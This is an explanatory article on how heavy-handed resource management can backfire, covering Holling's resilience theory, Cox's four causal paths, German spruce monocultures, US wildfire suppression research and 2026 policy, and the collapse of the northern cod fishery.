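# Ecological management failures as evidence about the limits of control

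## What is the claim that controlling nature backfires?

In ecology and environmental policy, the claim that control backfires refers to a pattern in which managers force an ecosystem to deliver one thing steadily, such as timber, fish or freedom from pests. They succeed for some years or decades, but then the ecosystem breaks down and they lose more than they gained. The best-known description of this pattern is *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, by the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe (1996). The political scientist James C. Scott found a similar pattern in planned cities and collective farms, and some writers on AI have since applied the lesson to training and governing AI systems.

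An intervention backfires, in the strict sense used here, when it leaves the thing its makers wanted to improve worse off than if they had done nothing. This excludes interventions that only fall short, such as a dam that holds back less water than its designers promised, and those with harmful side effects, such as a dam that works as planned but kills the river's salmon. These cases are easy to confuse with backfiring once a policy has ended badly.

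### Stability and resilience

Forests and fisheries, like markets, are complex adaptive systems, which means they have many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to outside interference. The parts adjust through feedback, in which a change in one part affects others and eventually affects that same part. Negative feedback reduces the original change, as when more mice feed more owls, which then eat the mice back down, while positive feedback enlarges it. A system with both kinds can have a threshold, a point beyond which a small further change moves it into a different lasting state.

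Holling, a Canadian who had studied predators and their prey, put these ideas together in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). The Santa Fe Institute later reprinted the paper among the founding works of complexity science, and Savage, in *Resilience Redounding*, credits it with exposing tensions between the field's standard concepts. Holling complained that ecologists had picked up from physics the habit of asking how far and how fast a population swings around its equilibrium. That question suits a machine with one task and predictable working conditions, but he thought it more useful to ask whether a lake or a forest, where unexpected things happen all the time, would persist at all.

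Holling separated two properties that ecologists had treated as one. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance and keep the same basic relationships between the system's parts. In a later essay, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling called the first "engineering resilience" and the second "ecological resilience". In this literature, "resilience" on its own usually means the ecological kind, the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system.

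A ball in a bowl illustrates the difference between stability and resilience. Stability is how quickly the ball returns to the bottom after a push, and steeper sides return it faster. Resilience is how hard a push the ball can take without going over the rim. Holling proposed measuring resilience by the area from which the ball still rolls back, which he called the domain of attraction, and by the height of the lowest point on the rim. A bowl can have steep sides and a low rim, and a system like that recovers quickly from small disturbances but not from a large one.

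A simple model explains the bowl. If N(t) is the number of insects in one generation and it determines the number in the next, then N(t+1) = f(N(t)), and the population stays constant where f(N) = N. Suppose that birds and parasites kill a growing share of the insects as the insects become more common, until the predators are full, and that the share killed falls beyond that density. Holling showed that this hump-shaped death rate, combined with a birth rate that declines with crowding, can produce three resting points. Predators keep the insects rare at the lowest, and crowding limits them at the highest. He called the middle one an escape threshold, because populations just below it fall back to the low level while those just above it climb to the high level.

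The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on balsam fir in eastern Canada, was Holling's main example. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. An outbreak needs extensive mature fir and a run of dry years. The insects then multiply faster than their predators can contain them, kill most of the mature fir and collapse for lack of food. The dead fir makes room for spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out, while young fir grows up to feed a later outbreak. The forest is very unstable, but Holling argued that these violent swings keep all its species in it.

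Holling found the opposite case in the Great Lakes, where a fishery was steady before it collapsed. The lake trout catch in Lake Michigan averaged around six million pounds a year between 1898 and 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The immediate trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built, although lampreys were still few at the time. Holling inferred that fishing had reduced the trout's resilience for decades without any visible sign, and wrote that without the lamprey, "it would have been something else".

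That last step goes beyond the data, because there was no unfished Lake Michigan for comparison. The lake herring of Lake Erie are better evidence of a threshold. They declined in the early 1920s, before pollution became severe, and did not recover when fishing eased. Holling also conceded that his sample of cases was "inevitably biased", that few systems had good long-term records, and that some badly disturbed ones had recovered completely.

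### How success is supposed to lead to collapse

The 1973 paper was mostly about how ecosystems behave, while Holling and Meffe's was about the people who manage them. They used "command and control" to mean heavy top-down control that tries to hold a system to a narrow target. (Economists use the phrase for regulation as opposed to market incentives.) They did not object to control in general. They open their article with a list of things that people control to good effect, from stored food to parasites and germs, and call the benefit undeniable "within certain arenas". They thought trouble begins when managers take methods that suit simple, well-bounded problems, where effects are proportionate to causes, and apply them to a natural world that is complex, nonlinear and poorly understood.

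At first, control succeeds. The spray kills the insects, or the hatchery fills the river with salmon. This success means less natural variation, because a steady yield by definition does not vary, and the reduced variation then makes the ecosystem less resilient.

Holling's 1996 essay gives the clearest explanation of why controlling nature can backfire. Some African grasslands contain both productive grasses that die in drought and deep-rooted grasses that survive it. Wild herds graze in intense bursts, which set back the productive grasses enough for the deep-rooted ones to persist. When ranchers instead keep cattle at a constant, moderate density, the productive grasses spread at the expense of the deep-rooted ones. This improves the pasture, but a later drought can then turn it into woody scrub. A fire service that puts out every small fire may similarly be reducing damage now while leaving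 the land more vulnerable later.

Once the original problem seems solved, the managing agency drops research and monitoring and concentrates on doing the same job more cheaply, so it learns less and less about the ecosystem. Meanwhile, businesses such as pulp mills and fishing fleets invest and expand to match the steady yield, and their owners press for subsidies and more control. A drought, storm or new pest that the old system would have absorbed then does more damage, because the ecosystem is less resilient and the economy has more to lose. Holling and Meffe argue that responding with still tighter control makes the pathology worse.

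The story has an ecological half and an institutional half, and either can happen without the other. A forest can lose resilience while the agency managing it watches closely, or stay sound after the agency has stopped learning. A case fits the full account only if it shows both the loss of resilience and the failure to learn. Many writers who retell these cases show only that an ecosystem collapsed and assume the rest.

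Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" was that managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation in resource systems". The rule is difficult to apply because a manager cannot keep all variation and still harvest anything, and deciding which variation is critical takes the kind of knowledge that Holling and Meffe believe managers usually lack. Holling's answer was to learn by experiment. Holling and Sundstrom (2015) recall in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* that the resilience paper led directly to adaptive management, in which managers treat their policies as tests and revise them as results arrive.

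### Cox's four paths

By the 2010s the pathology of command and control was one of the most popular theories in environmental governance, but people did not always mean the same thing by it. In *The pathology of command and control*, the environmental social scientist Michael Cox (2016) tried to clarify the theory. He took three influential works, by Holling and Meffe, by Scott and by the anthropologist James Acheson, broke their arguments into separate elements and mapped four causal paths between them.

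The enabling path covers the conditions that make trouble more likely. The system is hard to understand. A central authority has far more power than the people who make their living from the resource. Its technical experts have career reasons to recommend certain remedies, and its leaders have an uncritical faith in comprehensive planning, which Scott calls "high modernism". These conditions lead to what Cox calls a technical fix, which combines a simplified picture of the system, built around one or two measurable outputs, with a means of raising those outputs.

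On the panacea path, the authority applies the same fix everywhere, including places where it suits neither the land nor the people. On the suppression path, the fix removes parts of the system missing from the simplified picture, some of which turn out to have been necessary. Lock-in keeps the fix going. So much money and so many jobs depend on it that managers treat each new symptom with another fix instead of addressing the cause.

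Cox's diagram also shows a disagreement between his sources. In Holling and Meffe's account, the weakened system carries on until a shock hits it. In Scott's, every formal scheme depends on informal processes that it neither accounts for nor maintains, so a scheme that destroys them will run down even if nothing unusual happens. Holling and Meffe's account therefore predicts steady output followed by a sudden break, while Scott's predicts a gradual decline. A historian with good yield records could distinguish the two patterns.

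Cox argued that any governance involves some control, so the useful question is how much and of what type. Any understanding of a forest leaves things out, and no agency can afford to measure everything. A narrow target may even protect the wider system. Much of the US Endangered Species Act rests on this reasoning, since keeping a species alive requires keeping its habitat. The theory also doesn't imply that removing control would work, because users may then deplete a shared resource. Local communities also get locked into treating symptoms, and private timber companies simplify forests as readily as states do.

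Cox uses "command and control" to mean a "problematically large degree" of centralisation and control. This definition is weak because if control counts as command and control only when it causes problems, then command and control can never succeed, and the theory is true by definition. Anyone testing the theory has to decide how heavy the control was before looking at the outcome.

### The German forest

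Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with the most famous example. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, their forests could supply each year. Foresters measured sample plots, defined standard trees by size and age, and made tables that officials could use to estimate the wood in a whole forest. The tables left out the fodder, fruit, resin and kindling that villagers gathered, along with most of what lived in the forest. Over the following decades, foresters tried to make real forests resemble the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, very often Norway spruce, in even-aged rows that were easy to count and fell.

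The first crop grew very well, which Scott attributes to soil that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries. Because a rotation of spruce (the time from planting to felling) takes most of a human lifetime, the problem took about a century to become clear. Growth faltered in the second rotation, and Scott cites the German forester Richard Plochmann, who reported a 20 to 30 per cent loss of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Storms and insects also badly damaged stands where every tree was the same. German foresters responded with what they called forest hygiene, putting up nesting boxes to replace the missing hollow trees and bringing in ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended. They kept planting conifers, and Cox uses the episode as his example of lock-in.

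Specialists do not seriously doubt the simplification or the planting. But the profession was less united than the story suggests. The historian Richard Hölzl has pointed out that German foresters were warning of disease and exhausted soil under monocultures by the 1880s. The general fall in yield is the weakest part of the story. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the forester Julian Evans traces the evidence to a 1923 report of sickly second- and third-generation spruce in Saxony, and concludes that much of the problem came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Later studies did not confirm an extensive decline, according to *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and European forests now generally grow faster than they did 50 years ago.

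The faster growth does not vindicate the planters. Pretzsch and del Río attribute the changes in growth to airborne deposition and a changing climate, not to how foresters tend their trees, so extra nitrogen and warmth could be masking some damage to the soil. Comparisons from elsewhere offer some evidence that growing one species repeatedly is not enough, by itself, to ruin a site. In the Usutu forest in Swaziland, growers have clear-felled pure pine every 15 to 17 years over some 62,000 hectares, and on the main soil type the third crop held 11 per cent more wood than the second at the same age. Chinese fir has done much worse, with a drop of about 10 per cent in the second rotation and up to a further 40 per cent in the third, but Evans attributes much of that to growers stripping or burning off the organic matter after felling.

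If Evans is right about Saxony, the failure there belongs mostly on Cox's panacea path, because foresters planted one species where it did not belong. Scott's story is famous for a different fault, destroying the hidden workings of the forest. It is also unclear whether spruce forestry backfired in the strict sense. The foresters wanted timber, and a crop 20 to 30 per cent smaller than an exceptional first one may still have yielded more than the old mixed forest. Villagers did suffer real losses, but these were a side effect.

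Recent events fit Holling and Meffe's version better. *The New Forestry In Germany* (Organikos, 2022) excerpts Gabriel Popkin's reporting for *Science* about a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares of forest near Schwenda, in eastern Germany, in 2002. Neat rows of spruce shaded one of its hillsides until about 2017. By the summer of 2021, the hillside was bare ground and brambles, part of a huge dieback that climate change had set off. The case fits because a uniform forest had produced good yields for a long time and its owners depended on it when the shock came. But one hillside cannot show whether uniform planting was to blame or whether the climate had become too hot and dry for spruce even in mixed stands. That would take a comparison with mixed stands on similar ground.

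### Three claims of different strength

Holling's wording grew firmer over time. In 1973 he thought it "at least conceivable" that aiming for a maximum sustained yield might raise the chance of extinction. In 1996 he and Meffe wrote that command and control "usually" has unforeseen consequences, and in his essay of the same year he wrote that reducing variability "inevitably" reduces resilience. People who cite the pathology similarly shift between saying that control can backfire, that it usually does, and that it inevitably does, and each claim needs different evidence.

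The weakest version of the claim is that control sometimes backfires, which one well-documented case would prove. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't help a manager facing a pest outbreak decide whether to spray.

The strongest version of the claim is that control always backfires, so a single lasting success would refute it. Holling himself described one. Mammals and birds hold their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them, and use about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals to do so. They are also less resilient. By Holling's figures, the range of internal temperatures an animal can survive is about 40 degrees Celsius in cold-blooded land animals, 30 in cold-blooded water animals and 20 in warm-blooded ones. (The groups differ in many other ways, so the trend only suggests that control reduces resilience.) Yet mammals and birds have flourished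 for many millions of years. Holling's explanation was that five overlapping mechanisms, none very efficient alone, regulate their temperature and respond continually to changes in it, whereas a resource agency tends to rely on one efficient method and stop monitoring. So even if control always reduces resilience, it need not backfire.

The remaining claim, that control tends to backfire under stated conditions, is the one most worth testing. Together, Holling, Meffe and Cox name five conditions: a narrow target, a system with poorly understood thresholds, a single means of control, an agency that has stopped monitoring, and an economy that cannot do without the yield. A fair test needs cases with and without these conditions, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and an estimate of what would have happened without the control. The plantation records show how hard it is to choose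 cases this way. Most of the older comparisons between rotations were made, as FAO notes, because someone was already worried about the yield, while vast areas of plantation with no reported trouble went unmeasured.

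## Did putting out every fire make forests burn worse?

For much of the twentieth century, American fire policy had a narrow target, putting out every wildfire quickly, and one main means of reaching it. Those are two of the conditions under which critics expect control to backfire. The case is easier to test than the German spruce because satellites have recorded for decades how severely each patch of western land burned. The evidence supports a yes for dry conifer forests, where land that has missed its regular mild fires tends to burn more severely when a fire comes. The argument is much weaker for shrubland and high mountain forest, and nobody has shown that the country as a whole would have lost less over the century if crews had let fires burn.

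### The 10 a.m. policy

In August 1910, gale-driven fires burned about three million acres of Idaho, Montana and Washington, most of it in two days, and killed more than 80 people, most of them firefighters. The US Forest Service was five years old. Its leaders concluded that they could have prevented the disaster with enough men, trails and lookouts to reach fires while they were small. In 1935 the agency made this belief a standing order, the 10 a.m. policy, which required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported or, failing that, to aim for 10 a.m. the next day. Fires burned less land over the following decades, partly because the weather was cooler and wetter.

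Meanwhile, ecologists were using fire scars in old tree trunks to work out how often the forests had burned before. Many stands of ponderosa pine, a thick-barked western tree, had burned every 5 to 30 years, mostly in low fires that cleared the ground and left the big trees alive. Lightning started some of these fires and Native Americans lit others. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026), the Forest Service moved away from the 10 a.m. policy in 1971 and began letting some fires burn for the good of the land. It dropped the rule altogether in 1978, but Bobbie Scopa, a firefighter for 45 years, told reporters that the agency still extinguishes more than 95 per cent of the fires on its forests.

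### Two ways suppression can make fires worse

The suppression paradox is that putting out a fire today leaves fuel that makes later fires harder to put out. A low fire would have burned up fallen needles and branches and killed many of the seedlings. Without it, over years or decades, the debris piles up and the seedlings grow into small trees, which flames can climb into the crowns of the big ones. A fire in the crowns usually kills big trees that could have survived one on the ground.

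The suppression bias occurs immediately, even if the forest does not change. Crews put out mild fires more easily than severe ones, so the fires that remain are disproportionately severe. Suppose lightning starts 100 fires, 90 of them mild and 10 severe, and crews put out 85 of the mild fires and one of the severe ones. Nine of the 14 remaining fires are severe, so the severe share has risen from 10 per cent to 64 per cent, even though the crews made no fire worse.

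So the bias alone is not strictly a backfire. It does lasting damage when the missing mild fires would have done something useful, above all using up fuel, and the resulting fuel buildup is the paradox again. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) named the bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* and argued that it also affects public opinion. If crews put out nearly all the mild fires, most people see only disastrous ones and have little reason to support letting some fires burn.

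### Five million simulated fires

Kreider and colleagues wanted to measure the bias separately from the effects of fuel and climate. Crews fight fires almost everywhere, even in remote wilderness, which leaves virtually no land for comparison, so the team used a computer model. Each run had 1,000 fires, which started on random days of a 150-day season and each had their own wind and fuel moisture. The model burned each fire five times under identical conditions, changing only the firefighting. In one version, nobody fought the fire. In three others, crews reached the fire after four hours, two hours or one hour and then fought whatever escaped, with less success the hotter it burned. In the fifth, crews fought intense fire harder than mild fire, the reverse of the usual pattern. The team repeated this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, for a total of five million fires, and then did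 the same for 25 levels of fuel.

Under maximum suppression, in which crews arrived within an hour, the average fire burned more than twice as large a share of its area at high severity as it did with no firefighting. Average severity rose by 0.21 points on a scale from zero to three. Without firefighting, the climate would have needed about 102 years of further drying to raise severity by as much. (That figure assumes a high-emissions future, so with slower warming it would be longer.) Firefighting also changed how quickly the burned area grew as conditions got worse:

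| | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Targeting intense fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Despite these doubling times, suppression still lowered the total area burned. The area grew faster under maximum suppression because it started so low. Crews stop nearly all fires in a mild climate and a much smaller share in a harsh one, so the burned area climbs from a small base towards the level it would have reached without suppression. Kreider and colleagues think this faster growth is itself harmful, because people get used to a certain amount of fire and then have to adapt quickly.

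Firefighting in this model can only remove fire, and no fire changes the fuel available to later fires. Suppression therefore cannot increase the total area that burns severely in the model, only the share of burned land that does. Kreider and colleagues say their results may be conservative because real suppression also lets fuel build up. That is fair, but the simulation cannot show whether suppression increases the total area that burns severely, because that depends on the fuel buildup it leaves out.

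Their most quoted result is that the largest 1 per cent of simulated fires accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned under maximum suppression, against 4 per cent with no suppression. The 91 per cent figure is realistic, as the largest 1 per cent of actual US fires account for 98 per cent of the area. The 4 per cent figure is probably too low for any real landscape. The simulated fires met no rivers, roads or old burns, and they spread for as long as the weather allowed, so they would have been more alike in size than real fires are.

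Suppression that targeted intense fire, which Kreider and colleagues call "progressive" by analogy with progressive taxes, did better than no firefighting. Crews made no early attack and later concentrated on the hotter parts of the fire. The share burning at high severity was 17 per cent lower than without firefighting, and average severity fell to what unsuppressed fires would have had in the climate of 17 years earlier. However, hot fires are the hardest for crews to stop, and a small fire left alone may grow beyond their control. The strategy also works in a narrower range of weather as the climate dries. But Kreider and colleagues found that even easing from maximum to moderate suppression removed much of the bias.

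### What a mild fire does for the land

*The air pollution benefits of low-severity fire* (Higuera-Mendieta and Burke, 2026) tested the suppression paradox in California by using two decades of satellite measurements to compare land that had burned mildly with similar land that had not. It found that a low-severity fire cut the probability of a very severe wildfire in the same place by 92 per cent. The risk stayed lower for about a decade, and unburned land up to five kilometres away also benefited. Higuera-Mendieta described the benefit to neighbouring land as "maybe half as big", according to Stanford University's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%*.

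The immediate drop of 92 per cent is not surprising, because land that burned last summer has little left to burn. The decade of protection is the more important finding. It implies that putting out a fire today can leave a place at higher risk for years.

Higuera-Mendieta and Burke were mainly interested in prescribed burns, which crews light on purpose in safe weather. California has done too few of these to study at scale, so they used mild wildfires as a proxy. Víctor Resco de Dios, a forestry researcher at the University of Lleida, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study assesses benefits of prescribed forest fires for air pollution* that the evidence therefore bears directly on whether to let some wildfires burn. Mild wildfires are also better evidence about suppression than prescribed burns are, because they are the fires that crews have been putting out. However, land that burns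 mildly may be damper or more open than the land around it, and so less likely to burn severely anyway. The researchers aimed to estimate a causal effect, but statistical adjustment can't completely rule out this possibility.

Other studies also found that milder fires reduce the intensity of later ones, but their estimates of the reduction differ. An earlier analysis of California's conifer forests, *Low intensity fires mitigate the risk of high intensity wildfires*, estimated a 64 per cent reduction in high-intensity fire (margin of error 41 to 78 per cent) and found that it lasted at least six years. According to UC Davis' *Less Severe Forest Fires Can Reduce Intensity of Future Blazes*, the effect of a mild or moderate fire can last up to 20 years in some climates.

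Prescribed burns have had a smaller measured effect. *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 places in the western United States that land managers treated between late 2018 and spring 2020 and that wildfires then reached in the extreme 2020 season. Federal records gave only a central point and an acreage for each treatment, so the researchers drew a circle of that acreage around the point and compared it with a ring of equal area just outside. The treated land burned 16 per cent less severely, with a margin of error from 8 to 24 per cent. The researchers also placed 100 sets of imaginary treatments at random inside the same fires, and none showed an effect as large.

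The 16 per cent average understates the effect of burning because it includes 60 places where crews only thinned the trees with machines. Treatments that used fire reduced severity by 27 per cent, while thinning alone reduced it by about 8 per cent, which could have been chance. The estimate for burning rose to 36 per cent where California's own maps gave the exact outline of a burn, so the circles probably included some untreated ground.

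These numbers are consistent with the 92 per cent. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke measured the chance that a very severe fire would happen, while Kelp and colleagues measured average severity on land that a wildfire had already reached. The treated patches also averaged only 55 acres, and some of the fires around them covered hundreds of thousands of acres.

Prescribed burns also create smoke, and both groups tried to weigh this against the smoke they prevent. Kelp and colleagues estimated that the burns reduced smoke by 14 per cent overall, after allowing for burned land that no wildfire reaches. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke simulated burning 500,000 acres of Californian conifer forest every year from 2010. Smoke rose by about 50 per cent in the early years, but by about year four the cumulative total was lower than it would have been without the burns, and after a decade it was 10 per cent lower.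 People would blame a government that tried this for the smoke well before they could see the benefit.

### Forests and shrublands that always burned severely

Neither mechanism can have much effect where mild fires were never common. Chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California, normally burns intensely and grows back. In shrubland, Higuera-Mendieta and Burke found that protection faded within four years and did not clearly reduce very severe fire. Kelp and colleagues found no effect on severity there. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues, 2013) discusses research by Moritz, who concluded that suppression does not cause large fires in California's shrublands even in the long term. The fires that destroyed parts of Los Angeles in January 2025 burned largely through this kind of vegetation in very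 strong, dry winds, so a century of firefighting is probably not to blame for them.

High mountain forests of spruce and lodgepole pine are usually too cool and damp to burn, and many go a century or more without fire before a dry summer brings one that kills most of the trees. Effective firefighting has existed for less time than that, so it cannot have caused much unusual build-up of fuel. The 1988 Yellowstone fires, which affected about a third of the park, shocked the public but were within the normal range for such a forest.

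Even severe fires can make later ones less likely. *In Alaska, Wildfires Help Prevent Future Burns* (Scharping, 2026) describes a study by Gaglioti and colleagues of Alaskan fires from 1984 to 2020. Fire there clears mature forest, and the young growth that replaces it is less flammable. Young stands burned again at between a tenth and a thousandth of the rate of older ones, and a simple model estimated that Alaska would have five times as much fire activity without this effect. Putting out fires could therefore raise the risk of later ones even in forests that never had regular mild fires, though this evidence is mainly about how often land burns, not how severely.

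Climate accounts for much of the recent trend. In a widely cited 2016 paper, John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated that human-caused warming had roughly doubled the forest area burned in the western United States since 1984. The other half can't be assigned to suppression, because drought does more damage where there is more fuel. The two effects multiply, so there is no correct way to divide the total between them.

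The best evidence in favour of suppression comes from Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, which improved its firefighting in 1999. Brotons and colleagues calibrated a model on fires from 1975 to 1988, when firefighting was weak, and then simulated the years from 2000 to 2010 using the actual weather. About 43,000 hectares burned in those years, less than in any of their 100 simulations without suppression. Strong suppression cut the simulated burned area by 84 per cent on average, and by about 89 per cent over two decades in simulations of a future with more bad fire years. The share of the burned area due to large fires also fell, from over 80 per cent to around 70 per cent, whereas in Kreider and colleagues' model suppression concentrated the burning in a few big fires.

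Twenty years may be too short for extra fuel to matter, and the Catalan model also limited its effect. Brotons and colleagues took the potential size of each fire from historical records, so extra fuel could help a fire escape control but could not make it larger than past fires. Their result shows that strong suppression can achieve its immediate aim even as the weather worsens. The 10 a.m. policy also achieved its immediate aim for decades, and Holling and Meffe's argument would lead us to expect this early success.

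### When permitted fires escape

Letting fires burn, or lighting them, can also end in disaster. In April 2022 the Forest Service lit a prescribed burn in the mountains of northern New Mexico in dry, windy weather. The fire escaped and merged with a second one, which had smouldered since the agency burned piles of cut wood that winter. Together they burned about 340,000 acres. The Spokesman-Review's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* describes the combined fire as the largest and most devastating in the state's history.

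Lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on July 4, 2025. The National Park Service at first tried to keep the fire within chosen boundaries instead of putting it out. About a week later, strong winds drove it past those boundaries, and it destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and dozens of other buildings. It eventually burned roughly 145,000 acres.

About 99 per cent of prescribed and managed burns stay within their planned area, according to The Spokesman-Review. That is reassuring, but one escape can do more damage than hundreds of successful burns prevent. Judging the practice as a whole would require comparing all the losses from escapes with all the losses avoided. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke's benefit-cost ratio of about five to one covers only smoke and excludes the cost of the burning itself, which they put at roughly $170 an acre.

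Managers also risk more blame for letting a fire burn than for putting it out. Everyone knows which official permitted a fire that destroys a lodge, but nobody can trace a severe fire back to the decision to put out a smaller one 20 years earlier. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore tend to put out too many fires, even if they accept all the research on fuel.

### The return to full suppression in 2026

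Federal policy has recently moved back towards putting out every fire. In May 2025 the Forest Service's new chief, Tom Schultz, called for crews to extinguish fires "as swiftly as possible". *Should we suppress wildfires 'as swiftly as possible?'* (KUNC, 2025) reported that this concerned some people who study fire policy. In January 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, created the US Wildland Fire Service to take over firefighting from the department's land management agencies. In a memorandum of April 8, he told senior officials to begin the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire under the department's management (Richards, 2026, *Burgum's wildfire mandate*). The memorandum also required explicit approval for prescribed burning after a certain point in the fire season (Eisner, 2026, *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI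 are impacting forest fires*).

Schultz set the same rule for the national forests on April 28, writing in the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) that the agency would manage every unplanned fire under full suppression. He called fire "a natural and necessary part of our landscapes" but pointed to the danger that extreme fires pose to firefighters, towns and public money. He also cited the agency's record in 2025, when the national forests had the most fire starts since 2016 but crews held the area burned to nearly half the ten-year average.

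Burgum's reason was that small fires could explode in that year's weather if crews let them take hold, according to Richards (2026), in *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*. Brian Fennessy, who heads the Wildland Fire Service, answered critics by asking where in the West they wanted to put fire on the ground. That is a reasonable question in a severe drought, because the benefits that Higuera-Mendieta and Burke measured come from fires that burned mildly, and few fires stay mild in extreme heat and wind.

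Schultz's figures for 2025 are less persuasive. Supporters of suppression would expect a low total in a single year, but so would opponents, who think the harm comes later. The figures also aren't adjusted for the weather.

Many fire scientists and former firefighters objected. Timothy Ingalsbee, a fire ecologist and former Forest Service firefighter, told Eisner that the policy went against decades of research and what Indigenous people had taught about burning. Others doubted that agencies could carry it out. Scopa estimated that federal agencies would need another 30,000 to 40,000 firefighters and would still fail. The Forest Service has about 11,800. By August the country had been at its highest level of firefighting alert for several weeks, and the commander at a fire of nearly 130,000 acres in Utah was working without some of the crews and engines he or she had requested. When crews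 are this scarce, sending them to a remote fire that threatens nobody can leave a town with less protection.

Fire officials at Interior now have the final say on whether to let a fire burn, a decision that used to belong to land managers. Policy researchers also object to this change, arguing in Resources' *To reduce wildfire risk, agencies need to manage both fire prevention and response* that a separate fire service will have little incentive to pursue any goal except suppression. Fennessy replied that fire officials and land managers still share offices and talk every day. Both claims could be true, since the two groups can talk every day and still be accountable for different results.

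Whether the policy does lasting harm depends mostly on how long it continues and how much burning crews do at safer times of year. One season of full suppression adds only a little fuel. But Johanna Nosal, who worked for the Forest Service for 15 years, said nearly every administration she served under suspended managed fires in at least one year. If each dry year counts as an emergency, a drying climate will make the suspensions permanent. Schultz promised in the letter to use prescribed fire in the highest-risk areas, which could make up for some of the lost managed fire. The Forest Service burned 2.1 million acres this way in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. By its own count, it had treated nearly two million acres by June 2026, though that figure may include thinning.

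The new policy may be less absolute than it sounds. Schultz denied reviving the 10 a.m. rule and said the agency was not committing to a deadline. Wilcox (2026), in *Federal Wildland Fire Terminology and Systems/Tools Alignment Requirements*, told federal agencies to stop using the terms "managed fire" and "less than full suppression", but defined suppression as either extinguishing a fire or confining it. A crew that steers a fire away from houses and lets it burn out against a ridge is therefore carrying out full suppression. This gives commanders useful freedom, but it will make the policy harder to evaluate, because researchers reading the records will struggle to tell whether crews confined a fire because it was too dangerous to approach or because the forest needed to burn.

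## Why did the northern cod collapse under scientific management?

The northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed mainly because boats killed a far larger share of the fish each year than managers intended. Government scientists overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s, so managers believed they were meeting their fishing target when they were exceeding it. After the scientists corrected the error in 1989, the government still set a quota nearly twice as large as its own target implied. Deaths from causes other than fishing rose sharply in the early 1990s, and researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse these explain. The case differs from that of American fire crews, who did meet their target for decades before the harm appeared.

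### From the 200-mile limit to the moratorium

Northern cod live in the waters off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland and on the northern part of the Grand Bank. Europeans had fished them for more than four centuries when catches began to climb steeply in the late 1950s, peaking at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, attribute the rise to foreign fleets, led by those of Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, which took roughly 690,000 tonnes in 1968. All three worked for Canada's fisheries department, and two of them had written the 1987 stock assessment whose errors they describe. An international commission introduced quotas in the early 1970s, but they were higher than the fleets could catch. The stock kept shrinking, and by 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

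In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles and cut other countries' shares of the catch. It planned to rebuild the spawning stock, the total weight of adult fish, to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. Until then the fleet would fish at a rate of 0.16. This rate, called fishing mortality (F), compounds through the year. If other causes kill cod at a rate of 0.2, as the scientists assumed, an F of 0.16 removes about 13 per cent of the fish in a year, an F of 0.2 about 16 per cent and an F of 1 about 58 per cent. In 1983 the scientists decided that the spawning stock had reached its target and raised the recommended rate to 0.2.

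The plan seemed to work at first. Baird and colleagues later estimated that the weight of cod in the sea grew about two and a half times between the mid-1970s and 1984. Then it began to fall, because unusually few of the fish born in 1983 and 1984 survived to join the stock, while boats kept catching between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) estimated that the fishing mortality rate (F) for older cod was above 1 in 1989 and 1990, at least five times the intended rate.

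The spawning stock is estimated to have fallen from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to 22,000 tonnes in 1992, a loss of almost 99 per cent. A drop of 500,000 tonnes in the estimated weight of catchable cod between 1991 and 1992 forced the government to act, and the fisheries minister closed the fishery on July 2, 1992. *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (Hutchings, 2022) puts the job losses at 30,000 to 40,000, about a tenth of the working population, while Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* gives about 30,000.

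### The largest catch a stock can sustain

Fishery management of this period rested on the idea that a fish stock produces a surplus, which people can take every year without reducing the stock. The simplest version is the surplus-production model:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − catch

B is the weight of the stock, r is its growth rate when fish are scarce and food is plentiful, and K is the weight at which crowding stops growth. A very small stock grows little because it has few parents, and growth also slows as the stock nears K. Growth is greatest at B = K/2, where it equals rK/4, the maximum sustainable yield. To obtain this yield, managers must first let the fleet remove half of the fish, so a falling stock can look like a sign that the plan is working.

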